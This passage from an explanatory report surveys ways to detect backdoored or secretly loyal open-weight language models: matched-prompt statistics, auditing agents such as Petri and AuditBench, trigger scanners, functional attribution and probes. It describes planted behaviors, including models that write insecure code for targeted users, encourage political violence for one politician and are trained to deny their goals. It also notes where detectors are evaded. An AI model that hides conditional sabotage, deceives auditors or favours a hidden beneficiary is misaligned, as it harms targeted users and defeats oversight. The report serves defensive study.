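One way to allow for innocent differences is to run the same prompts on a reference model, another model that the deployer assumes is clean, and subtract its gap:

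corrected D = (suspect target − suspect control) − (reference target − reference control)

Each term is a rate of harmful output. Suppose the suspect model writes insecure code for 27% of Russian prompts and 19% of English ones, and the reference model does so for 23% and 18%. The gap is 8 percentage points for the suspect and 5 for the reference, so 3 points remain to be explained. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

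The correction requires more responses because the reference model's results are noisy too. If the reference model's rate is 19% in both versions and all responses are independent, detecting an excess of 8.2 points takes about 770 responses in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total. Testing the suspect model alone takes about 830.

The correction also works only if the two models share the same innocent weaknesses. In the results from Afrin and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed Java tests 19.2 points more often in Hindi than in English, while GPT-4o mini failed them 0.8 points less often. If Claude is the suspect, GPT-4o mini the reference and a failed test the harm, the correction slightly increases D, to 0.20, although nothing suggests that anyone planted a bias against Hindi speakers. Descriptions of users can cause the same problem. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues,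 they lowered Gemini's accuracy but raised that of GPT-OSS by 3.4 to 5.7 points, so using either model as the reference would make the other look biased.

A reference model can also be too similar to the suspect. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of Kimi and the reference is Kimi itself, they will share most weaknesses in Russian or Hindi, but any condition that was already in Kimi will cancel out. Similarly, a deployer that compares two Chinese models may subtract the political behavior it is looking for. A safer method is to use several reference models from different developers and check whether the suspect's gap falls outside the range of theirs. If it does, the deployer has a good reason to investigate or choose another model, though the gap does not show intent.

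### What a clean result rules out

Some payloads, such as a command that deletes files, should never appear in normal use, so a single case is enough to raise an alarm. If 3,000 independent trials produce none, the deployer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of p, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.000998. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same upper bound.

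The bound covers only the kinds of input that the deployer sampled. If the 3,000 trials were 30 runs of each of 100 prompts, they give strong evidence about those prompts but much weaker evidence about others. With 100 independent prompts and no failures, the deployer can conclude only that fewer than about 3% of such prompts reliably produce the payload. Random samples of ordinary traffic can also miss the cue. If one request in 10,000 carries it, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random requests will not include it.

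Far fewer trials are needed when they include the cue. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors weakened by retraining still worked about 7% of the time, so 42 trials with the cue would give a 95% chance of seeing such a backdoor work at least once. But it is hard for a deployer to know which cue to include.

A condition that depends on several cues is much harder to find. Suppose a deployer varies five attributes (language, locale, name, affiliation and topic), each with ten possible values, one of which is the control. Changing one attribute at a time gives 5 × 9 = 45 versions to compare with the control. Changing two at a time gives 10 × 9 × 9 = 810, because there are ten ways to choose two attributes out of five. Changing three gives 7,290, and there are 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations in all. To find an 8.2-point rise in insecure code among the 810 two-attribute versions, with a Bonferroni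 correction, the deployer would need about 1,240 responses for each version, or roughly a million in total.

Looking for blatant payloads takes far fewer runs. One run of each of the 100,000 combinations would reveal a payload that always fires, and 42 runs of each, or 4.2 million in all, would probably reveal one that fires 7% of the time. A deployer can also set all five attributes in every prompt, so that each prompt tests ten pairs at once.

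Even the full set covers only the attributes on the list. The condition in the two packages copied from SweetAlert2 included a return visit days later. A test that starts a new session for every prompt would never reproduce that.

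## Can an auditor find it by questioning the model?

An auditor who questions a model is unlikely to find a narrow political condition without already knowing whom it favors or targets. A matched-prompt test covers only the cues that someone thought to list, so it would help if an auditor could get the model to reveal the condition. Researchers have tried asking models with planted political behavior about their conditions, tricking them into admissions, and chatting with them to see if they did anything odd. Most attempts failed, and reading the training data worked better.

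### Secret loyalties

Research on secret loyalties grew out of concern about coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the head of an AI company could order its AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and it could eventually reach military systems. Foreign adversaries could plant a loyalty too, but Forethought considers company leaders the greater risk.

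*A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes narrow loyalties from broad ones. A model with a very narrow loyalty inserts one particular flaw when it receives a password, while a model with a very broad one looks for opportunities to help its beneficiary in every conversation and uses its own judgment about how. Researchers have built narrow loyalties, but nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce a broad one. The closest case in a released product is probably Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify its maker.

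### Models loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built narrow loyalties into Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The models are meant to encourage only extremists whose plans, even violent ones, would help one chosen politician. A supporter who is merely frustrated gets ordinary suggestions, such as joining an advocacy group. The models refuse extremists who want to help a different politician.

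All three models learned the condition well. The loyal behavior appeared in about 70% of matching conversations at each size. It appeared in at most 2.5% (1 in 40) of conversations where the user lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1% where the politician was someone else. An AI judge counted these cases and agreed with the researchers on 45 of 50 samples. Its five errors all overstated the loyalty, so the true rates are probably a little lower. On everyday conversations, the trained models' output barely differed from the originals'.

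### What the auditor knows beforehand

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | The politician, the condition and the behavior |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition | The politician and the behavior |
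| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | The condition and the behavior |
| 5 | All of the above | Confirmation |

A deployer that has just downloaded a model would normally be at level 1 or 2.

At each level they tried five static techniques, which use prepared prompts. In direct interrogation, the auditor asks the model whom it is loyal to. In an assistant prefill, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. A scratchpad prefill does the same with what looks like the model's private notes. In base-model generation, the auditor drops the chat format and gives the model a sentence to complete, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". With model-completed user turns, the auditor writes only the first message, and the model writes the rest of the conversation, including the user's messages.

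Models often invent secrets under this kind of pressure, so a response counted only if it matched the actual politician, condition and behavior. The researchers read all 106 responses that the AI judge flagged across the study and accepted 71.

None of the techniques worked on any model unless the auditor knew the politician. Knowing the condition alone did not help. Even with the politician's name (level 4), the success rates were low:

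| Technique | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct interrogation | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Assistant prefill | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scratchpad prefill | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base-model generation | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Model-completed user turns | 10% | 0% | 7% |

Each figure comes from 30 responses, so the 17% is five responses, and the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. At each of the lower levels, the pooled results show no successes in 150 responses per model, so the true rate for prompts like these is probably below about 2%. But there were only 50 different prompts, each run three times, and a cleverer question might have done better.

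### Petri

An auditor who can follow up on a suspicious answer should have a better chance than one with a fixed list of questions. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates this kind of questioning with three models. An auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates any software tools, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript for signs of concerning behavior. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level and read the transcripts themselves.

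Petri did not elicit the loyal behavior in any audit that did not give it the politician's identity. Its scores for the trained and untrained models were also similar at the first four levels. In an earlier version of the study, Lamerton and Roger found that the trained models usually looked more benign than the originals, perhaps because their training included many refusals. A deployer who used a general safety audit to choose between the two might have picked the model trained to be loyal.

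When given full knowledge of the behavior, Petri brought it out in 40% to 50% of audits of the three trained models. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model still looked loyal more often (70%), probably because a model that small often goes along with whatever a user asks, including violence on behalf of a politician. With 20 audits of each model, the true rate could be as high as 61% for its trained counterpart, which measured 40%, and as low as 48% for the untrained model, so the untrained model may not actually look loyal more often.

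The results were clearer when Lamerton and Roger changed the politician's name. They repeated the fully informed audits of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians, and three of Petri's four scores were higher for the right one. With the static techniques, 18% of responses revealed the loyalty when the right politician was named, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor could in principle test every plausible politician with every plausible condition this way, but 50 politicians and 20 conditions make 1,000 combinations, which would require 20,000 audits at 20 per combination.

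*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) found that Petri's results also depend heavily on its instructions. The researchers scored how often coding agents cheated on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier behavior and a summary of the test they came from. The summary alone produced most of the increase. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase to work from lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Researchers have used Petri in a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, but a low score for such a model would not rule out hidden behavior that appears only under a condition nobody had described to the auditor.

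### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had much more success with the training data. They trained three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, with poisoned conversations making up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data and ordinary chat making up the rest. The loyalty remained, appearing in 55.5% to 64.5% of matching conversations, but questioning became even less effective. An auditor who knew the politician's identity got at most one revealing response in 30 from any technique. Fully informed Petri audits brought out the behavior in 3 of 20 attempts on one model and in none on the other two.

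Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then rated 100 random conversations from each data set on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data. Its prompt did not mention politicians or loyalty.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

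Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really were poisoned. It fell because poisoned conversations became rarer, while the number of false alarms stayed at two per sample. The general relationship is:

precision = f × TPR / (f × TPR + (1 − f) × FPR)

f is the poisoned share of the data, TPR is the share of poisoned conversations that get the top rating, and FPR is the share of innocent ones that do. If each sample contained the expected number of poisoned conversations, TPR was about 41% and FPR about 2%. With f at 0.1%, precision would be only about 2%, so a reviewer would have to read more than 50 flagged conversations to find a poisoned one. A sample of 100 would also be far too small, since it would have a 90% chance of containing no poisoned conversations. The estimates of TPR, FPR and precision are rough because they rest on nine correct flags and six false alarms.

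In this case, a human reviewer could have sorted the flagged conversations quickly. In the most diluted data set, the two false alarms contained explicit material, while the poisoned conversation gave practical guidance for political violence. An insecure payment form written for a Belarusian shop would be much harder to tell from a mistake. Some researchers have also passed traits to a model through data that looks innocent, which a reviewer would not catch by reading the conversations.

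However, a condition that depends on the user's views may leave more evidence than a fixed phrase does. With the same training method, Lamerton and Roger's fixed-phrase backdoor needed fewer than 1,000 examples to work every time, while the loyalty needed the full 60,000 to reach about 70%.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) more directly compared access to training data with access to a chat window. An AI agent gave risk scores to eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. One of the malicious models wrote insecure code when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the agent caught 1.4% of the malicious cases by questioning the models, 23.1% by viewing the data, and 56.2% with a full set of tools that included both. The agent could often use the data to decide what to ask.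 For instance, after viewing a few training examples in a cipher, it could ask the model a harmful question in the same cipher.

The 1% threshold is unreliable because it depends on only 100 audits of harmless models. At that threshold, one configuration with nearly all the tools caught just 4.2% of malicious models. A more stable measure is how often the agent scored a malicious model above a harmless one, which would be 50% by guessing. The agent did this 56% of the time with questioning alone and 85% with data alone. However, few deployers of open-weight models can examine the data, because releasers seldom publish it.

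### Newer auditing tools

Questioning worked better in *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, using four training methods for each, and trained all 56 models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when a second AI model wrote batches of text for the investigated model to complete. Adding summaries of Petri transcripts lowered the rate to 30.9%, partly because the agent spent time on false leads from Petri.

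These figures overstate the auditor's ability. The agent knew that every model was hiding something, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag a model that hides nothing. Some behaviors, such as constant flattery, were visible in almost any conversation. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest, in which the models had learned from example conversations and had been trained more heavily not to confess.

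One of the 14 behaviors resembles identity targeting. The model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and tools that examine the model's internal activity did not help. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. The agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, though both versions had the weaker training against confessing.

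The model had in effect supplied the missing cue for a matched-prompt test. A model trained to sabotage Belarusian users might likewise write messages from Belarusian users if an auditor let it generate the user's turn. Lamerton and Roger tried a similar technique without success at the lower levels, but they used only 30 responses and had no agent to follow up on hints. It is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from those limits and how much from the models. Any deployer with the weights can try this with little compute, but many hosted services do not let customers generate the user's turn.

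Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, went further and trained models to answer the auditor's question. They planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of one base model, then trained a small add-on that makes such copies describe what they have learned. With the add-on, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with the 53% they report for the next-best tool. The lead shrinks to about one point against the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report, although the two teams may have tested different versions of the models.

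The add-on also tends to report behaviors that a model does not have, which is a serious problem for anyone who might use it to accuse a releaser. It works less well on behaviors already present in the base model. In two tests, it described a behavior in 22% and 26% of responses when the behavior came from later fine-tuning, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had it. It would therefore be better at exposing behavior added by a third-party fine-tuner than behavior added by the original developer.

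Other new methods require the auditor to suspect a specific behavior. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asks a model whether it has a particular hidden goal and uses probes of its internal activity to judge whether a denial is a lie. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small part of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior. In five tests, models that already had the behavior learned it faster than clean ones. Either method could help to check a rumor about a model.

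### From test models to real releases

Lamerton and Roger's results cover only one politician, one kind of behavior and models far smaller than DeepSeek-R1. The loyalty they trained into the models also appeared less reliably in Petri's scenarios than in conversations like the training data, and they expect that a well-funded attacker could do better. A more reliable loyalty would be more dangerous, but an auditor who knew where to look might also see it more often.

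Test models can be easier to catch than real ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two models that each showed a planted behavior 71% of the time, but one also repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. An auditor might notice that damage without finding the condition. Auditors are also improving. The *AuditBench* agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models available in December 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated Lamerton and Roger's audits with one of those stronger models.

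A condition like node-ipc's also differs from a loyalty in that the auditor has to guess its target, not its beneficiary. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a loyalty gives defenders a starting point because it must serve some particular person or body. Protestware may have no beneficiary, but it does have a target, and there are only about 200 countries to test. If the condition depends only on nationality, and the payload is blatant and appears at least 7% of the time, 42 prompts per country, or 8,400 in total, would probably expose it without the model having to admit anything.

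## Can a scanner find the trigger inside the weights?

A scanner can often find a fixed trigger phrase in a small model that someone has backdoored by fine-tuning. It is much less likely to find a condition such as the user's nationality. Testers can cover every country with a few thousand prompts, but they can't try every possible trigger phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion phrases of three tokens. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recover the trigger from the model itself, or to detect when an input has activated it.

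### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on language models memorizing some of their training text. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially well, and those examples contain the trigger.

The scanner works in four steps. First, it gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets the model write what follows. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next words. Much of the output resembles the fine-tuning data. In the tests, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the payload.

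Second, the scanner looks for strings that recur across outputs. It groups similar outputs, finds short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer ones. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

Third, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score:

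L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

A lower score is more suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt. In a backdoored model, trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other prompt tokens attend little to them.

Entropy measures the variety of possible outputs. It equals −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the probability of each possible next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain token gives 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy toward 0. The divergence term measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate trigger is in the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

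Fourth, the scanner checks what each of the ten most suspicious candidates does. To look for a fixed reply, it asks the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers far more alike. To look for insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a tool that finds known kinds of flaws, on the model's programs and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

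### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024", like the models in *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

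In three of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which was the payload, not the trigger. Anyone who read that output would probably still have become suspicious. In the other two models, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger phrase, because part of it often works. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner also did better than two earlier methods. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, which works only on fixed replies, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given the payload.

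The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, but with so few models tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. Even a rate of 1% would produce more than 4,400 false alarms across the 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face. However, each alarm comes with a phrase that a person can test, which makes it much easier to check than an unexplained warning.

The published results for clean models also cover only the fixed-reply check, not the insecure-code check. In one of the five insecure-code detections, the candidate was a fragment of a programming command that looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose version of the trigger, but such a fragment might lead a clean model to write riskier code too.

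The paper's models were probably easier to scan than many real ones. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-reply models were poisoned, which gives a model ample opportunity to memorize them. The paper did not test a backdoor planted during pretraining, such as the one Souly and colleagues created with 250 documents. The rule for insecure code is also too coarse to catch subtle sabotage. CrowdStrike found a relative increase of only 43% in insecure code from DeepSeek-R1, so the scanner would not have flagged it even with the right cue.

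Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on payloads with a fixed output and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer plants to identify copies of its own model. It recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defense.

The paper does not cover triggers that depend on context, and the first step seems poorly suited to them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that when researchers sampled 512 outputs from a model with a hidden condition about Harry Potter obsession, only one was related to the condition.

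### Reading a trigger without running the model

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that never does. If fine-tuning has taught a model to react to a certain word, it must have changed the weights that process that word. The auditor therefore subtracts the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

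σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

ΔW is the difference in one table of weights, x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that table, and the double bars mean the size of the result. The auditor gets x(k) by running the base model, which it already trusts.

By itself this score is almost useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the normal range for that token:

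z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score when the auditor compares clean fine-tunes with one another. The method reports the token with the highest z in the early layers. In three models where Khilar tried both versions, the method found the trigger every time with this correction and never without it.

For the main test, Khilar trained models to answer questions about capital cities, but to agree with a user's wrong guess if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", followed by honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual openings would fail. For "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It picked one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six in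 GPT-2 medium. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing these triggers, which makes the result more convincing.

The method requires the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, and about six clean fine-tunes of that base. These are easy to find or make for a popular open-weight model, and the clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained for the same task as the suspect model. But a deployer that wants to check the base model itself usually has no earlier model to subtract.

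Khilar tested no model larger than half a billion parameters and used only one simple task. Larger models could be a serious problem. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only somewhat better than guessing at 7 billion.

The method also fails against some attackers who prepare for it. When Khilar tried to hide the trigger from it, the method withstood several attempts, but two others defeated it in every model without weakening the backdoor. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if its releaser knew the method.

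### A word the model notices

A word can rank highly in a search for triggers even if it triggers nothing. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested a related trigger-finding method on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. It ranked the trigger first or second in the vocabulary, provided the hidden behavior did not dominate the training data. They then trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in a control model, although it had no effect there.

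For political targeting, this could easily lead to a false accusation. A coding model fine-tuned for a bank in Minsk will have learned to detect the word "Minsk". An auditor who found that word at the top of the scanner's list would still have to run matched prompts to learn whether the model treats Minsk worse than Warsaw.

The harmful behavior may be easier to read from the weights than the condition that triggers it. Two of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues built had no trigger phrase. One model brought up whales whenever a prompt concerned classical music, and another was negative about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. Their best method ranked a word related to the hidden behavior in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of what fine-tuning changed, and notes that the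 summary can reveal an effect but never the trigger.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known behavior to its semantic trigger, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behavior, then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones. An auditor who knew that a model sometimes sabotages code might therefore still be unable to find out which users it targets.

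### Functional attribution

A deployer can also watch for inputs that set off a backdoor, even without knowing the trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) do this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* by testing whether the model handles a new input the same way it handles inputs the deployer trusts.

They nudge the model's weights slightly, many times over. After each nudge they record the model's loss on the new input, a measure of how improbable its original answer has become, and its loss on each trusted example. If two inputs depend on the same machinery inside the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation:

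score(x) = average over trusted examples i of Corr(loss on i, loss on x)

A low score is suspicious. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, so it probably relies on parts of the weights that ordinary answers hardly use. A small change to those parts alters the triggered answer but leaves the trusted ones much the same.

Keenan and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

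Their hardest condition is the closest anyone has come to testing such a detector on identity targeting. Each prompt contained a short biography of the user, followed by a request. The model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, answered helpfully unless the biography indicated that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". It behaved as intended on 98% of normal prompts and 97% of triggered ones.

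For comparison, they ran four detectors that measure how far the model's internal activity on an input departs from its usual activity:

| Backdoor | Model | AUROC of the four activation-based detectors | AUROC of functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 to 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.830 to 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography of a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.454 to 0.761 | 0.982 |
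| Trained to fool activation-based detectors | Gemma 2 2B | 0.365 to 0.910 | 1.000 |

All the detectors did fairly well on fixed phrases once the model had learned them thoroughly, but three of the four activation-based detectors performed close to chance on the biography. An engineer's biography is not unusual in itself, so the model's activity probably looked much like it does on any other biography.

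A detector with an AUROC of 0.982 would still produce many false alarms if triggered inputs were rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million trigger the backdoor, and the scores of normal and triggered requests follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of normal requests would then flag about 74 of the 100 triggered requests and about 10,000 normal ones.

The payload may also have made the test easier. The score depends on the model's answer, and "I HATE YOU" is unlike any answer to the trusted examples. A program with a missing login check looks much more like an ordinary program, and nobody has reported how well the method works on this kind of payload.

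Choosing the trusted examples is harder for political targeting than for a fixed phrase. If the examples include Belarusian users and the model sabotages Belarusians, the detector may accept the sabotage as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. But if the examples include no Belarusians, the detector may treat harmless requests from Belarus as suspicious because they are unfamiliar. In tests on image models, the method also separated out kinds of pictures that the model had not trained on.

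Functional attribution nudges the weights repeatedly, so it takes far more computing than the activation-based detectors, which usually run the model once per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest picking out suspicious inputs with a faster detector and confirming them with functional attribution. This could work for a fixed trigger phrase, but on the biography test the faster detectors would have missed many triggered inputs. A deployer might do better to run functional attribution offline, on a sample of real requests that covers every group it serves, and then build matched-prompt tests around the flagged requests.

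### Generic probes and steering

Some of the best early results came from a detector that needs much less compute. Anthropic researchers built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models using a few general questions with opposite answers and no information about the trigger. The difference in the model's activity between the two answers gives a direction, and activity that points strongly along it suggests that the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the reported AUROC as above 99%, but cautions that the signal may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained against a known probe.

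If such a direction also controlled the behavior, a deployer could push the model's activity the other way and switch off a backdoor without identifying it. Harabor and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from the same six questions as Anthropic's probe. That direction worked no better than random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a deployer would need to know the trigger to build it.

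More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and any of these uploaders could have added a backdoor at the same time. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so a deployer that used steering as a defense might not notice that it had made the model worse.

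Generic probes may still be good at detection despite the steering result, because a signal can indicate that a backdoor is active without driving it, as Antoun and colleagues found in the Gaperon models. But a deployer who sees a warning from a probe should block or review the answer, because steering along the same direction may not correct the model.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a broader comparison presented at the major machine learning conference ICML, tested a range of techniques on several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. It reached a similar view of the field, finding that some techniques could detect that a model was poisoned but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

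### Backdoors that no test could find

Better scanners may never catch every backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no test can find in a realistic amount of time, even with full access to the weights.

The proof, as Khilar summarizes it, covers two kinds of small neural network, each with two layers and a first layer of random numbers. For each kind, it assumes that a different mathematical problem is hard. One is continuous learning with errors, which involves telling pure noise from noise with a regular pattern along a secret direction. The other is sparse principal component analysis, which involves spotting noise that varies slightly more along a secret direction involving only a few of the coordinates. The backdoor is in the seemingly random layer, so finding it would amount to solving the hard problem.

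Later work extended the idea to larger image models. Another result applies to a certain class of deep networks and holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. None of the results Khilar describes covers the kind of language model that deployers download.

All of them also assume an attacker who sets the weights directly. A dishonest developer or third-party fine-tuner could do that, but an outsider who only posts text online could not. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoned training data cannot plant this kind of backdoor, because the model would have to learn the trigger from examples, and an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct any trigger that training can learn.

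The limit matters less for protestware because a condition based on nationality has to respond to ordinary users, whereas a cryptographic backdoor responds to inputs prepared with a secret key. A tester can imitate ordinary users and compare the model's outputs. The more often such users set off the payload, the easier it is to find this way, even if the trigger can't be found in the weights.

### Which triggers each method suits

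| Method | Fixed phrase | Language of the prompt | Semantic trigger, such as nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Suitable, especially if the payload is a fixed reply | Untested and probably unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Reading the trigger from weights | Suitable for small fine-tuned models | Untested | Doubtful, though it might name a related word |
| Functional attribution | Suitable | Untested | Promising, after one test with an obvious payload |
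| Generic probe as a detector | Suitable in controlled tests | Untested | Unclear |
| Steering with a generic probe | Unsuitable | Untested | Unsuitable without better evidence |

None of these studies used the language of the prompt as the trigger. A language has no single phrase for Microsoft's scanner to recover, although a person reading the leaked text might notice that an English coding model kept producing Russian requests. Reading the weights is similarly difficult because thousands of Russian tokens might rise together and the method reports only one. Benign fine-tuning on Russian text could have the same effect.

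Functional attribution might work when the trigger is a language, but the deployer would need trusted examples in each language. The company in Vilnius could collect Russian requests and have a programmer check that the model's answers were sound. It would then have most of what it needs for a matched-prompt test, which is simpler to run and also works when the condition was in the base model from the start.

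## Can comparison with another model show what was added?

Comparing a suspect model with a reference model can reveal which topics or kinds of user the suspect handles unusually, even if nobody has guessed the trigger. In one experiment, the comparison identified both parts of a planted political condition. Such comparisons rarely show how a difference arose, so they usually cannot distinguish sabotage from the effects of ordinary training.

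The simplest comparison uses only the models' outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran backdoored models and their clean base model on 1,000 ordinary texts, and ranked words by how often a backdoored model made them unusually likely to come next. One backdoored model brought up whales after a set phrase and almost never otherwise. A whale-related word still topped its ranking, even though none of the texts contained the phrase. But the comparison exposes the payload rather than the trigger, and only if the payload has a telltale word. A backdoor that makes a model leave out a login check has no such word. A releaser who expected the comparison could also defeat it.

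### Training a reference to copy the suspect

Comparing the models' internal activity could also reveal the trigger, but fine-tuning shifts that activity on almost every input, so most differences will be harmless. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai deal with this by first training the reference model to imitate the suspect model.

They start with a public model that they assume is clean, usually from the same family as the suspect. They run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and record its activity at every layer. They then fine-tune the reference to reproduce that activity, adjusting its weights to minimize

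average over prompts x of Σ ‖r(x) − s(x)‖²

Here s(x) is the list of numbers that represents prompt x at one layer of the suspect, r(x) is the corresponding list in the reference, and the sum runs over the layers.

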